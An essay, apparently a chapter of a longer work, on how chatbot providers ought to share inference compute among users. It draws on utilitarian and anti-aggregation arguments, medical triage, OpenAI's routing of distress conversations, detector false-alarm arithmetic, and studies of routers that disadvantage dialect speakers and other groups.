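The result depends on the shape of the curves. If B could also reach 0.9 but needed twice as much compute to reach each level, maximising would give B less than half of a small budget and more than half of a large one, as with the hard question in the earlier example. Extra compute may also not help B. In Arabic, for example, the smaller version of Qwen3Guard caught more hateful messages than the larger one.

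The rule also treats B's limit of 0.6 as fixed. If a developer neglects a language in training, compute improves answers less for its speakers, and the rule then gives them less compute as well.

### Whether the numbers should count

We can calculate which option produces the largest total, but that doesn't show that the total is what matters. According to *utilitarianism*, the best-known view on which it does, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever enjoys it. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek rejects the adding-up on which this view depends. He imagines six people who will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance.

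Taurek argues that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If told that five deaths are worse than one, David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five would lose more than he would. Their losses also don't add up to a larger loss that somebody suffers, just as many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine that somebody has. Taurek concludes that an outsider who owns the drug may also give it to David.

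Adding up tiny improvements can have a similar effect on how a provider allocates compute. Suppose it can improve a million people's answers by 0.001 each or 1,500 people's answers by 0.5 each. The first option adds 1,000 to the total and the second adds 750, so a provider that maximises the total would help the million, although none of them would notice the difference.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered Taurek point by point. He argues that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, but that this permission does not extend to an outsider with nothing to lose. One person might reasonably judge fifty headaches to be worse than a migraine, and fifty people with one headache each suffer about as much in total, even though nobody feels all of it. Parfit also denies that saving more people shows unequal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for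 more." *Don’t Count on Taurek* adds that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices.

Parfit's answer is convincing when each person would lose the same amount. If a provider could restore a medical service to either one person or a million, tossing a coin would be absurd. But Parfit does not rule out that one serious harm can matter more than any number of much smaller ones. The person facing it may be the worst off, or may have a more urgent claim, even if the smaller harms add up to a worse outcome. Someone who accepts this could help the 1,500 without denying that numbers count.

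A coin toss is also a poor way to share compute because compute, unlike David's dose, can be divided. Tossing a coin for all 0.4 units gives A an average quality of 0.148 and B 0.099. Splitting the units equally gives A 0.163 and B 0.109, which is better for both.

The objection that applies to the two-group model is the *separateness of persons*, which John Rawls pressed against utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when they have a tooth filled. Utilitarianism applies the same reasoning to a whole society, where the person who loses and the person who gains may be different people. Taurek's coin is not really the issue in this model, because the two groups are the same size.

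Spending compute where it helps most can mean taking it from one kind of question and giving it to another. If everyone asks both kinds equally often, each user is better off on average and has little reason to object. But if the two kinds come from different people, one group loses every time and gets nothing back. Studies of adaptive allocation measure the gain over a set of questions, so their results look the same in both cases.

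Taurek makes a similar point with the example of an island whose residents pay equally for a rescue ship. Most of them live in the north. If nobody knew where they would be when the island's volcano erupted, everyone could agree to send the ship to the larger group, since this gives each of them the best chance of rescue. But the few who live in the south know they will usually be in the smaller group, so the same payment buys them a smaller chance of rescue. They could reasonably ask for a fairer policy, a lower contribution or some other compensation.

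An Odia speaker who pays for a chatbot may be in the southerners' position. If the provider gives less compute to requests in Odia because they benefit less from it, this user can expect a smaller share on nearly every request for the same monthly price. Someone who asks a mixture of easy and hard questions in English can't predict whether they will get more or less. Parfit's answer to the ship problem was that the five should pay David's share. For a chatbot, that would mean charging a lower price to people who get less compute. This would settle the complaint about money, but it would do little for someone who needed a correct answer about a medicine.

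### Utilitarian replies

Utilitarians can reply that their view already protects people in B to some extent. Each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before, which is why A's lead never exceeds 0.405 units. Gains in answer quality may also matter less as answers improve, since going from a useless answer to a passable one probably matters more to most people than going from good to excellent.

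If every doubling of quality is worth the same to a user, benefit follows the logarithm of quality. The logarithm of *0.9 × (1 − e^−c)* is the logarithm of 0.9 plus the logarithm of *(1 − e^−c)*. The limits of 0.9 and 0.6 then only add fixed amounts that compute can't change, and equal shares give the largest total benefit, whatever the budget. The assumption about doublings concerns how much an answer helps someone, and is separate from the view that benefits to worse-off people count for more (see "Priority for the worse off and a minimum for everyone").

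Badly served people may also have more at stake, because someone with no doctor or lawyer to ask may gain more from a small improvement than someone with both. If an improvement is worth twice as much to people in B, maximising the benefit from one unit of compute gives B 0.64 units and A 0.36. B's quality rises to 0.285 and A's falls to 0.270, so B, which lost most under the simpler calculation, now has higher quality than A.

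Both replies depend on facts that could be different. In the lecture discussed earlier, Sen objected that if a disabled person got half as much happiness from any income as someone else, maximising total happiness would give the disabled person less income. The same could happen with compute for users who find an answer harder to act on, for example because the nearest pharmacy is a day's travel away. A utilitarian has to accept whatever the facts imply, but people in B may feel their claim to decent service shouldn't depend on how efficiently they turn compute into well-being.

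The most practical utilitarian reply is to raise the limit of 0.6 through better training. If the limit rose to 0.9, four units would give both groups a quality of 0.778, and the total would rise by about 0.255, roughly sixty times what the provider gains by moving from equal shares to the maximising division. Training costs money too, but a provider that wanted the largest total would try better training before taking compute away from B.

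### Answer quality and actual benefit

All of these calculations put a value on a better answer. Most research on adaptive allocation only counts correct answers, so a mistake in a puzzle matters as much as one that destroys a company's records. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this for software tasks by giving each task a weight from 0 to 2 for the harm a wrong solution could do, with the highest weight for failures such as corrupted data or a security hole. Extra compute should then go to the tasks with the highest *w × Δ*, where *w* is the weight and *Δ* is how much the extra compute raises the chance of success.

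In a study of 300 tasks, harm and difficulty were almost unrelated, so a router that selects only for difficulty will miss many dangerous tasks. The hardest tasks also gained least from stronger systems (a correlation of −0.78), mostly because those systems couldn't solve them either.

Since nobody could reliably predict *Δ* in advance, He and colleagues tested a simpler rule that ranked tasks by likely harm alone. A small model estimated the harm from each problem report, and they sent the quarter of tasks with the highest estimates to stronger systems. Success on the most harmful group was 51.1%, compared with 19.4% when they chose tasks at random and 29.0% when they chose by predicted difficulty. Overall accuracy was about 18% in all three cases, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed this improvement.

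The most harmful group contained only 44 tasks, and a language model assigned the weights, so the exact figures could easily change. On maths problems, where harder questions gained more from extra compute, choosing by difficulty worked better than this rule. Still, the experiment shows that a provider can protect people from serious errors without using more compute.

Even a good estimate of harm based on the text of a request misses much of what determines how much extra compute would help. A nurse and a parent may ask about the same dose in the same words, but the nurse can check the answer in a reference book, while the parent may act on it at once. To spend compute where it does the most good, the provider would have to know which of them is asking, and some users will have good reasons not to disclose who they are.

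## Triage by need and urgency

Hospital emergency departments also have to decide quickly how much is at stake for people they know little about, which they do by *triage* (from the French *trier*, to sort). In *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, Iserson and Moskop (2007) use the word only for decisions that meet three conditions: care is at least slightly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient, and that worker follows an established plan. Sorting patients serves no purpose when doctors can treat everyone at once or have nothing to treat them with.

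Triage would be hard to defend without these conditions. If care isn't scarce, nobody needs to wait, and if nobody assesses the patients, the order is guesswork. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, add that established rules distinguish triage from decisions based on prejudice or whim. But meeting the conditions doesn't make triage fair, since a plan could put officers before privates. Moskop and Iserson think the most compelling justification for triage may be utilitarian, but they ask whether the same reasoning would let surgeons kill a healthy person whose organs could save several others.

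### Severity, urgency and capacity to benefit

Triage can be based on several things that are easy to confuse. *Severity* is how bad a patient's condition is, *urgency* is how soon treatment must start to do any good, and *capacity to benefit* is how much treatment would improve the patient's prospects. Suppose a factory explosion injures three people and only one doctor is there (the figures are invented).

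| Patient | Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment must start within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, crushed chest | 1% chance of survival | 5% chance of survival | 1 hour |
| Ben, chemical in one eye | Loses the sight of that eye | Keeps his sight | A few minutes |
| Carla, internal bleeding | 10% chance of survival | 90% chance of survival | 2 hours |

Ana has the most severe injury, Ben has the most urgent one, and Carla has the most to gain from treatment. The doctor should probably start rinsing Ben's eye, which takes only a moment to set up, and then operate on Carla. Ana gets little more than pain relief, even though she is the worst off.

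Military surgeons disagreed about which patients to treat first. Iserson and Moskop trace the earliest formal system to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's surgeon, who wrote of the 1812 Russian campaign that the dangerously wounded should come first, whatever their rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for also delaying treatment of patients who would probably die anyway. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, even a patient whom surgeons could save might have to wait if the operation would take as long as treating a dozen others. This is close to the equal-marginal-benefit rule, with the surgeon's time in place of compute.

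Modern emergency departments usually treat the most urgent patients first and the rest in order of arrival, and everyone gets treatment eventually. In a disaster, doctors give more weight to how much each patient could benefit. According to *Disaster Medicine Triage* (2024), a teaching page for emergency medicine, they rarely decide to give a patient nothing, and most decisions are about the level of treatment. Disaster triage is therefore more like dividing compute than choosing who gets a single liver is.

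Requests to a chatbot differ in the same three ways. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Request | Severity | Urgency | Benefit from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who has just taken an overdose asks what to do | Very high | Minutes | Small |
| A patient asks whether a medicine they will start next week is safe with their others | High | Days | Often large |
| A shop's payment software fails on a busy Saturday | Moderate | Minutes | Often large |
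| A student asks for help with a competition maths problem | Low | Low | Often large |
| Someone asks for a birthday poem | Low | Low | Small |

Someone who has taken an overdose has a greater need than someone with a hard maths problem, but doesn't need more compute. The right answer is short (call an ambulance or a poison helpline now), and a minute of reasoning would only delay it. This person needs a fast model that reliably gives that answer. A router that allocates compute by difficulty would still give more to the maths problem.

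### Eight principles for sharing scarce treatment

In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) assess eight simple rules for allocating organs, vaccines and other scarce treatments. They reject rules based on irrelevant factors, but argue that rules that leave out something important can still form part of a larger system.

| Principle | Who comes first | Main objection | Verdict |
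|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Whoever wins the draw | Ignores whether someone would gain 40 years or four months | Keep |
| First come, first served | Whoever arrives earliest | Favours people with money, information and free time | Reject |
| Sickest first | Whoever has the worst prospects if untreated | Ignores how much treatment helps and who will become sick later | Reject |
| Youngest first | Whoever has lived the fewest years | Puts babies before young adults | Keep |
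| Most lives saved | The largest number of people | Ignores how long people have lived or could still live | Keep |
| Prognosis | Whoever would gain the most years | Ignores how those years are shared out | Keep |
| Instrumental value | People who can help others, such as vaccine workers | Open to abuse in deciding whose work counts | Keep for some public health emergencies |
| Reciprocity | People who made sacrifices, such as past organ donors | Can require intrusive inquiries | Keep for irreplaceable people with serious losses |

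They don't consider ability to pay a plausible rule for scarce life-saving treatment.

Their most surprising verdict is the rejection of "sickest first", since emergency rooms work this way. They argue that how sick someone is today is an arbitrary basis for choosing when a shortage is permanent. If surgeons give a liver to the patient closest to death, a healthier patient with a progressive disease may be just as sick next year and have no liver available. The rule seems to depend on the shortage being temporary, so that doctors can save the other patient later.

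Persad and colleagues combine five of the principles in their complete lives system. It favours people aged roughly 15 to 40, who have not yet had a full life but have begun to build one, and it considers how likely treatment is to succeed. They defend the system against the charge of discriminating against older people by arguing that everyone who is 65 was once 25, so the rule treats people differently at different ages without favouring one group for life. They describe the system as a framework rather than an algorithm, which leaves open how much weight each principle should have.

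Persad and colleagues designed the system for life-saving treatments in permanent shortage and said that using it for all health care would be premature, so their argument doesn't justify ranking chatbot users by age. Their case against relying on a single principle does apply to chatbots. A provider that considered only severity would use compute on requests whose answers it can't improve, while considering only benefit could lead it to neglect people in danger.

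The objection to "sickest first" is weaker for compute, because some shortages last only for a busy hour. A user who waits while someone in crisis gets help can use the same chips a few seconds later. But low usage limits on a free plan last longer.

Any rule based on need also rewards people who exaggerate their need. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres misrepresented patients' health to get them organs sooner. If a chatbot switched to its best model for anyone who sounded desperate, some users would learn to exaggerate their problems.

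### How OpenAI routes conversations about distress

The clearest example of triage in a chatbot is OpenAI's treatment of users in crisis. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. It explained that reasoning models spend longer working through the context. In its tests, they also followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

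By late September OpenAI was testing the system. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" and switched models for one message at a time. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this was wider than the acute distress in the original announcement. (Whether users should have known about each switch is a separate dispute, discussed in "Who decides and what users should be told".)

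The arrangement changed within weeks. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated its quick model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October and found that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking. ChatGPT would then send such messages to GPT-5 Instant, which could help sooner, if the user had chosen a non-reasoning model or automatic switching.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of replies meeting the company's standards from 27% to 92% on a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, and from 77% to 91% on a similar test about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI wrote the standards and graded the replies automatically. It chose hard cases, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Psychiatrists and psychologists found 52%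 fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies, so human review would not settle every case.

OpenAI met the needs of people in crisis with more compute in September and with better training in October. The change suggests that they have a claim to a good and timely answer, whether that takes more compute or less. OpenAI retired both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, and it doesn't appear to have said which model now handles these conversations.

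This routing only partly fits Iserson and Moskop's definition. A program takes the place of the health worker, and OpenAI has published its plan only in outline. Scarcity explains why not everyone gets the most careful model all the time, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI overrides a user's choice, which is closer to a doctor insisting on a second look.

Other users have little reason to object to the priority itself. Almost anyone could be in a crisis one day, so users could agree to the priority in advance, just as Taurek's islanders could agree on how to use the rescue ship before they knew where they would be.

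### Missed cases and false alarms

A nurse *under-triages* a patient with a heart attack by sending them to the waiting room, and *over-triages* a patient with heartburn by rushing them to the resuscitation room. For a chatbot, under-triage is a missed case and over-triage is a false alarm. When a condition is rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, that would be 500. A detector that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 475 real cases, miss 25 and raise 9,995 false alarms, so only 4.5% of its alarms would be real.

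In general, if *π* is the share of messages that are real cases, *r* is the share of these that the detector catches, and *φ* is the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*r × π / (r × π + φ × (1 − π))*.

For half the alarms to be real, this detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 2,100. The table shows two ways to reduce the false alarms. A stricter detector might catch 80% of real cases and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest. Alternatively, the original detector could be the first stage of a cascade, with a slower reviewer that recognises 90% of the real cases it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. (All the error rates are invented.)

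| Method | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
| Stricter detector | 400 | 100 | 1,000 | 29% |
| Original detector and reviewer | 428 | 72 | 500 | 46% |

Both methods miss more people in danger. The slower reviewer does better than the stricter detector on both counts but requires about 10,500 extra reviews.

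How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *B* the harm that a response prevents in a real case, and *C* the harm it does when the alarm is false. Responding is worthwhile on balance if

*p × B > (1 − p) × C*.

If the response is only a switch to a more careful model, *B* might be 100 times as large as *C*. Responding is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 1%, so the original detector is good enough even though more than 95% of its alarms are false. A novelist writing about a suicide may get an unwanted helpline number, but that does much less harm than a missed case.

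A false alarm can do much more damage when it leads to contacting someone's family. If *B* is only ten times *C*, *p* has to be above 9%, and the original detector is no longer enough. OpenAI's approach to teenagers follows this pattern. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company may notify parents in rare cases when both its system and trained human reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm. When the company is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the more restricted version for under-18s, a deliberate over-triage that adults can undo by verifying their age.

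The calculation uses averages, and a detector may make more mistakes with some groups than others (see "Neutral routing rules that disadvantage a group").

### The same answer for different users

An ordinary answer to an ordinary question can be dangerous for a particular person, so detecting crises isn't enough to protect everyone. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot how to get in shape for a big event. The chatbot suggests eating slightly less and exercising more, which is sensible advice for a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family but could seriously harm a 17-year-old who has few friends and has just finished treatment for anorexia.

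To measure the difference, the researchers put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on things like debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with each client's profile. The chatbots saw only the question, so o3 rated the same answers each time.

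Without a profile, GPT-5's health advice scored 5.1, which counts as safe. It scored 5.4 for clients with low vulnerability and 4.5 for those with medium vulnerability. For those with high vulnerability it scored 3.0, which counts as somewhat unsafe. The other two models showed almost the same pattern. So did the financial advice, except that its scores for medium vulnerability were close to those without a profile. A safety test that leaves out the user's circumstances therefore measures how safe the advice is for someone with low to medium vulnerability.

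Kempermann and colleagues next added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The safety score of advice for highly vulnerable clients rose from about 3 to almost 4, but it was still about a point lower than when the judge knew nothing about the clients. The choice of facts made little difference. In a survey, regular chatbot users ranked the details they would be most likely to mention. On health topics, an average of 4.5 of their top five details were also among the five that the professionals thought most important. Users therefore seem to know which details matter, but they may not actually type what they say they would disclose.

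The exact scores are uncertain. The researchers didn't check the judge model's ratings against those of human experts, and the model may mark down almost any advice when its prompt describes someone's debts and illness. They also used only three profiles for each level of vulnerability and topic. The direction of the gap is much more believable than its size, since diet advice is clearly riskier for someone who has had anorexia.

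Telling a chatbot more about oneself can also make its answers worse, as it did for the less educated Iranian user in the tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. A provider that uses personal details to protect people has to check for this effect.

Some companies have begun to test safety for particular groups. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included the company's first dedicated evaluations for users under 18. Age is one of the easier vulnerabilities to define, and similar tests for people with debts or eating disorders would be harder to design.

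### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

A triage nurse can take a pulse, notice that a patient is pale and ask where it hurts, whereas a router has only text to work from, which may be a single message. This is a serious weakness, but nurses make mistakes too. Iserson and Moskop describe agreement between staff who use the same five-level triage scale as good but not excellent. A chatbot can also ask for more information before it answers, which would often be the simplest way to find out whether a question about a dose comes from a nurse or a parent.

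Sometimes software has information that no nurse would get. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. She died by suicide after using an older version of ChatGPT as a therapist. Her messages contained signs of the danger, so better detection and a better response might have helped her, though nobody can know whether they would have.

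In other cases, a single request gives no sign of danger. A question about the height of a local bridge looks harmless unless the person asking wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The company didn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many cases the model still misses. The notes can't help someone who has never mentioned their distress, and users may dislike having a record of it.

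Users can also state their needs in advance, but the people who need help most may not manage it. Emergency departments avoid this problem by treating unconscious patients even if they haven't filled in a form beforehand. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that connects a user at risk with someone they have chosen. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that a person already in crisis may find it difficult to set up.

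The most important difference between medical triage and AI triage is the source of the scarcity. Surgeons can't order more donor hearts, whereas an AI company decides how many chips to rent, how many free users to accept and how much compute to use for training new models. It would therefore be odd for the company to cite scarcity as an excuse the way a field hospital can.

Medical scarcity is often a choice too. Governments and hospital owners decide how many nurses work on a Saturday night, and triage is still the right way to treat the patients who come in. Similarly, a provider that is short of chips this evening should put urgent requests first, even if it should have bought more chips last year. But doing so doesn't excuse the shortage, because the provider, unlike a triage nurse, sets the budget as well as deciding who waits.

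Giving careful replies to people in distress also takes less of a provider's scarce compute than it may seem. Suppose a careful reply takes ten times the compute of an ordinary one. Giving it to the 500 real cases in a million messages would increase total compute by only 0.45%. With the original detector from the example above, false alarms would get careful replies too, and the increase would be 9.4%. With the slower reviewer, it would be about 0.8%, plus the compute for the reviews. Most of the extra compute comes from not knowing who is in danger, so a provider that improves its detection can give those people careful replies with little added compute.

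## Neutral routing rules that disadvantage a group

A router that has no information about a user's race, nationality or first language can still send some groups to a weaker model more often than others. Routers cannot directly observe how hard a request is, so they rely on a *proxy*, a related quantity that is easy to measure. If the proxy differs between groups for reasons unrelated to difficulty, one group's requests get less compute than they need. When a rule disadvantages a group without mentioning it, European lawyers call this *indirect discrimination* and American lawyers call it *disparate impact*.

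### Short questions and weak models

*Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested whether a router responds to *register*, the variety of a language in which someone writes. Koul built a simple three-tier router that uses length as a proxy for difficulty. It compares each new text with a reference set of standard English texts. Texts as short as the shortest third of the set go to the weak tier, texts as long as the longest third go to the strong tier, and the rest go to the middle tier.

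The main test used sentences by real learners of English, each paired with a corrected version. The two versions have the same content, so a fair router would send them to the same tier. The tested router did so for about 95% of the 37,704 pairs. When the tiers differed, the learner's original went to the weaker one 1,272 times and the stronger one 474 times.

Koul also converted short factual questions into African American and Indian English with Multi-VALUE, the program that Pan and colleagues used for their dialect tests. After Claude Opus checked that every version kept the same meaning, 279 questions remained. The last column of the table shows moves down minus moves up, calculated from Koul's counts.

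| Text compared with its standard version | Pairs | Sent to a weaker tier | Sent to a stronger tier | Net share moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' sentences | 37,704 | 1,272 | 474 | 2.1% |
| Native speakers' sentences | 988 | 20 | 7 | 1.3% |
| African American English questions | 279 | 68 | 42 | 9.3% |
| Indian English questions | 279 | 101 | 34 | 24.0% |

Koul attributes the downward moves to missing function words, which are grammatical words such as "did" and "the". In African American English, "when did X air" can become "when X air", and English learners often leave out articles and prepositions. These omissions shorten the text, so the router treats it as easier.

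This is probably only part of the explanation for the learners. The native speakers' net share is more than half the learners', although Koul calls the effect among native speakers much weaker. Correcting a sentence seems to lengthen it slightly, whoever wrote it. The dialect questions show a larger effect, although a program wrote them.

The bias also depends on the proxy. Koul tried three others: the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure and two readability formulas, Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning fog. All three reversed the bias on the learners' sentences, because errors and missing punctuation made the text look more complex. Flesch-Kincaid sent 1,147 originals to a weaker tier and 2,194 to a stronger one. It also favoured Indian English, sending 11 questions to a weaker tier and 51 to a stronger one, while the other two proxies had no significant effect on the dialect questions.

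Koul's router is a model of a type of system, not a commercial product. Moslem and Kelleher's survey includes signals other than length, and providers rarely disclose which signals they use.

### Biased routing with no measurable loss

Koul then checked whether the misrouting made answers worse. The weak tier was Llama 3.2 1B, which can run on a phone; the middle tier was Llama 3.1 8B; and the strong tier was Claude Opus. Koul counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

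The misrouting caused no significant loss of accuracy. With the router's actual choices, accuracy was 43.0% in African American English and 34.1% in Indian English. If the questions had gone to the same tier as their standard versions, accuracy would have been 42.3% and 34.8%. Each difference is about two answers out of 279, with misrouting slightly raising accuracy in African American English and slightly lowering it in Indian English.

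This is surprising because the tiers differ so much in accuracy. If the 101 Indian English questions that moved down had been typical, dropping one tier would have meant 8 to 23 fewer correct answers. According to Koul, this is probably because the questions were all short and of similar length, so one missing word could push a question into a lower tier whether or not it needed a stronger model. The result may not apply to longer requests, such as a paragraph describing someone's symptoms, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of accuracy.

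The models themselves made a much clearer difference. The table shows the share of correct answers when one model answered every question.

| Model | Standard English | African American English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.179 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.258 |
| Claude Opus | 0.602 | 0.523 | 0.484 |

The strongest model had the largest gaps, and both were statistically significant. The only other significant gap was Llama 3.1 8B's loss on Indian English. The smallest model may have answered too few questions correctly for a gap to show. Like the dialect audits described earlier, these results suggest that the models cause most of the disadvantage and that a perfectly neutral router would not remove it.

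Access to the stronger model still matters to people who write in a dialect. Claude answered 48.4% of the Indian English questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.8%. Switching an Indian English speaker from Claude to Llama would therefore reduce accuracy, on average, by about twice the dialect gap within Claude. Koul's null result is reassuring only if the router rarely moves questions that require the stronger model.

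### Health costs as a proxy for illness

A well-known case from American health care shows how a neutral proxy can harm a group. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped select patients with complex needs for extra care. The algorithm's risk score used each patient's predicted health care costs as a measure of illness. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

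Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an industry estimate that such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year.

An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups. Its fault was that it predicted the wrong quantity, and a router can have the same fault if its developer trains it to predict something other than how much a stronger model would improve the answer.

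The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers to change what the algorithm predicted, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Combining predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

### Confident mistakes

Many cascades pass a request to a larger model only when the small model has low confidence in its own answer. This works badly for a group if the small model is often confident in its wrong answers to that group's requests.

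*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem in classifiers that *abstain*, or give no answer, when their confidence falls below a threshold. In an invented example of how abstaining can widen a gap, each group has 100 cases.

| Group | Accuracy without abstaining | Correct answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | Accuracy on the remaining answers |
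|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 8 | 80 of 82, or 98% |
| B | 60% | 30 | 10 | 30 of 60, or 50% |

Average accuracy on the remaining answers rises from 75% to 77%. Group B is worse off because most of its wrong answers are confident, so the threshold removes mainly correct answers.

Jones and colleagues found that letting classifiers abstain raised average accuracy on all five of their datasets but tended to widen the gaps between groups. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

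One dataset consisted of chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients with the condition but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Hossen, Rahman and colleagues tested cascades of small language models on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. When questions in all four languages were ranked together by confidence, the share sent to the larger model differed between languages by up to 30.33 percentage points. Confidence helped identify the small model's correctable mistakes in reading comprehension and topic classification. On harder questions that tested knowledge and reasoning, it did so barely better than chance, so there was little justification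 for unequal access to the larger model on those questions.

Routers that learn from examples can also disadvantage people because of what they ask about. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, tested RouteLLM and Not Diamond's open router. When set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, RouteLLM sent requests about self-harm to that model 19 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of the same length. This is close to the reverse of triage, although a stronger model isn't always better at handling distress. Not Diamond's router showed no clear gap for self-harm. Chen did not check the automatic filter that labeled the topics.

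On exam questions about medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law, both routers chose the weak model 13 to 42 points more often than on other questions. Chen compared them with a hypothetical router that knew in advance which model would answer correctly. That router's gaps were 1 to 11 points, so most of the difference did not improve accuracy. RouteLLM scored 1.3 points lower overall than choosing models at random with the same budget. Both routers are several years old, and newer commercial ones may do better.

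### When is a neutral rule wrong?

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, so they can disagree about whether a biased router is wrong if it does no measurable harm. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a harm-based account, on which wrongful discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would otherwise have been, and harm to people already badly off counts for more.

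Obermeyer's algorithm is clearly wrong on this account, because sick people missed out on care. Koul's router was at most slightly wrong in the test, because the answers were no worse. But a company that used such a router on millions of requests, some of them long and important, would still be taking a risk with its users.

The account also has to specify what people would otherwise have had. If the company would have given everyone the strong model, misrouting an Indian English speaker to a weaker one makes them worse off. If it could have afforded only the middle model for everyone, that speaker might gain even from a biased router, because some of their questions now reach the strong model.

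A purely harm-based account has trouble explaining wrongs that harm no one. Suppose an employer throws away every application from Black candidates, all of whom would have failed the qualifying exam anyway. Nobody loses a job, but the employer still seems to have wronged them. Lippert-Rasmussen's defenders can say that the employer has a bad character or a dangerous policy, but this doesn't explain the applicants' own complaint.

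Deborah Hellman explains that complaint in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). She argues that a distinction is wrong when it demeans people by treating them as less than moral equals. This depends on the distinction's social meaning, not on the decision-maker's intention or the amount of harm. Ordering Black passengers to the back of a bus demeans them even if the seats are just as good, while seating pupils by surname doesn't demean anyone.

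A hidden length threshold looks more like seating by surname. Short questions have no history as a mark of inferiority, and many come from people who write standard English. A router that sent African American English to a weaker model because of the dialect itself would be very different, since people have long treated that dialect as a sign of low intelligence. If users learned that a length rule had the same effect and the company kept it anyway, the rule might come to have a similar meaning.

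In a 2018 essay, Hellman adds a reason that applies directly to indirect discrimination. She argues that people have a duty to avoid *compounding injustice*, which means carrying an earlier wrong forward into a new disadvantage. The health algorithm did this by turning unequal access to care into a reason for giving less care. The case against the router is weaker because leaving out "did" is a feature of a dialect, not an injury. But if a model performs worse in that dialect because developers filtered such text out of the training data, sending its speakers to weaker models could add to a disadvantage that developers created.

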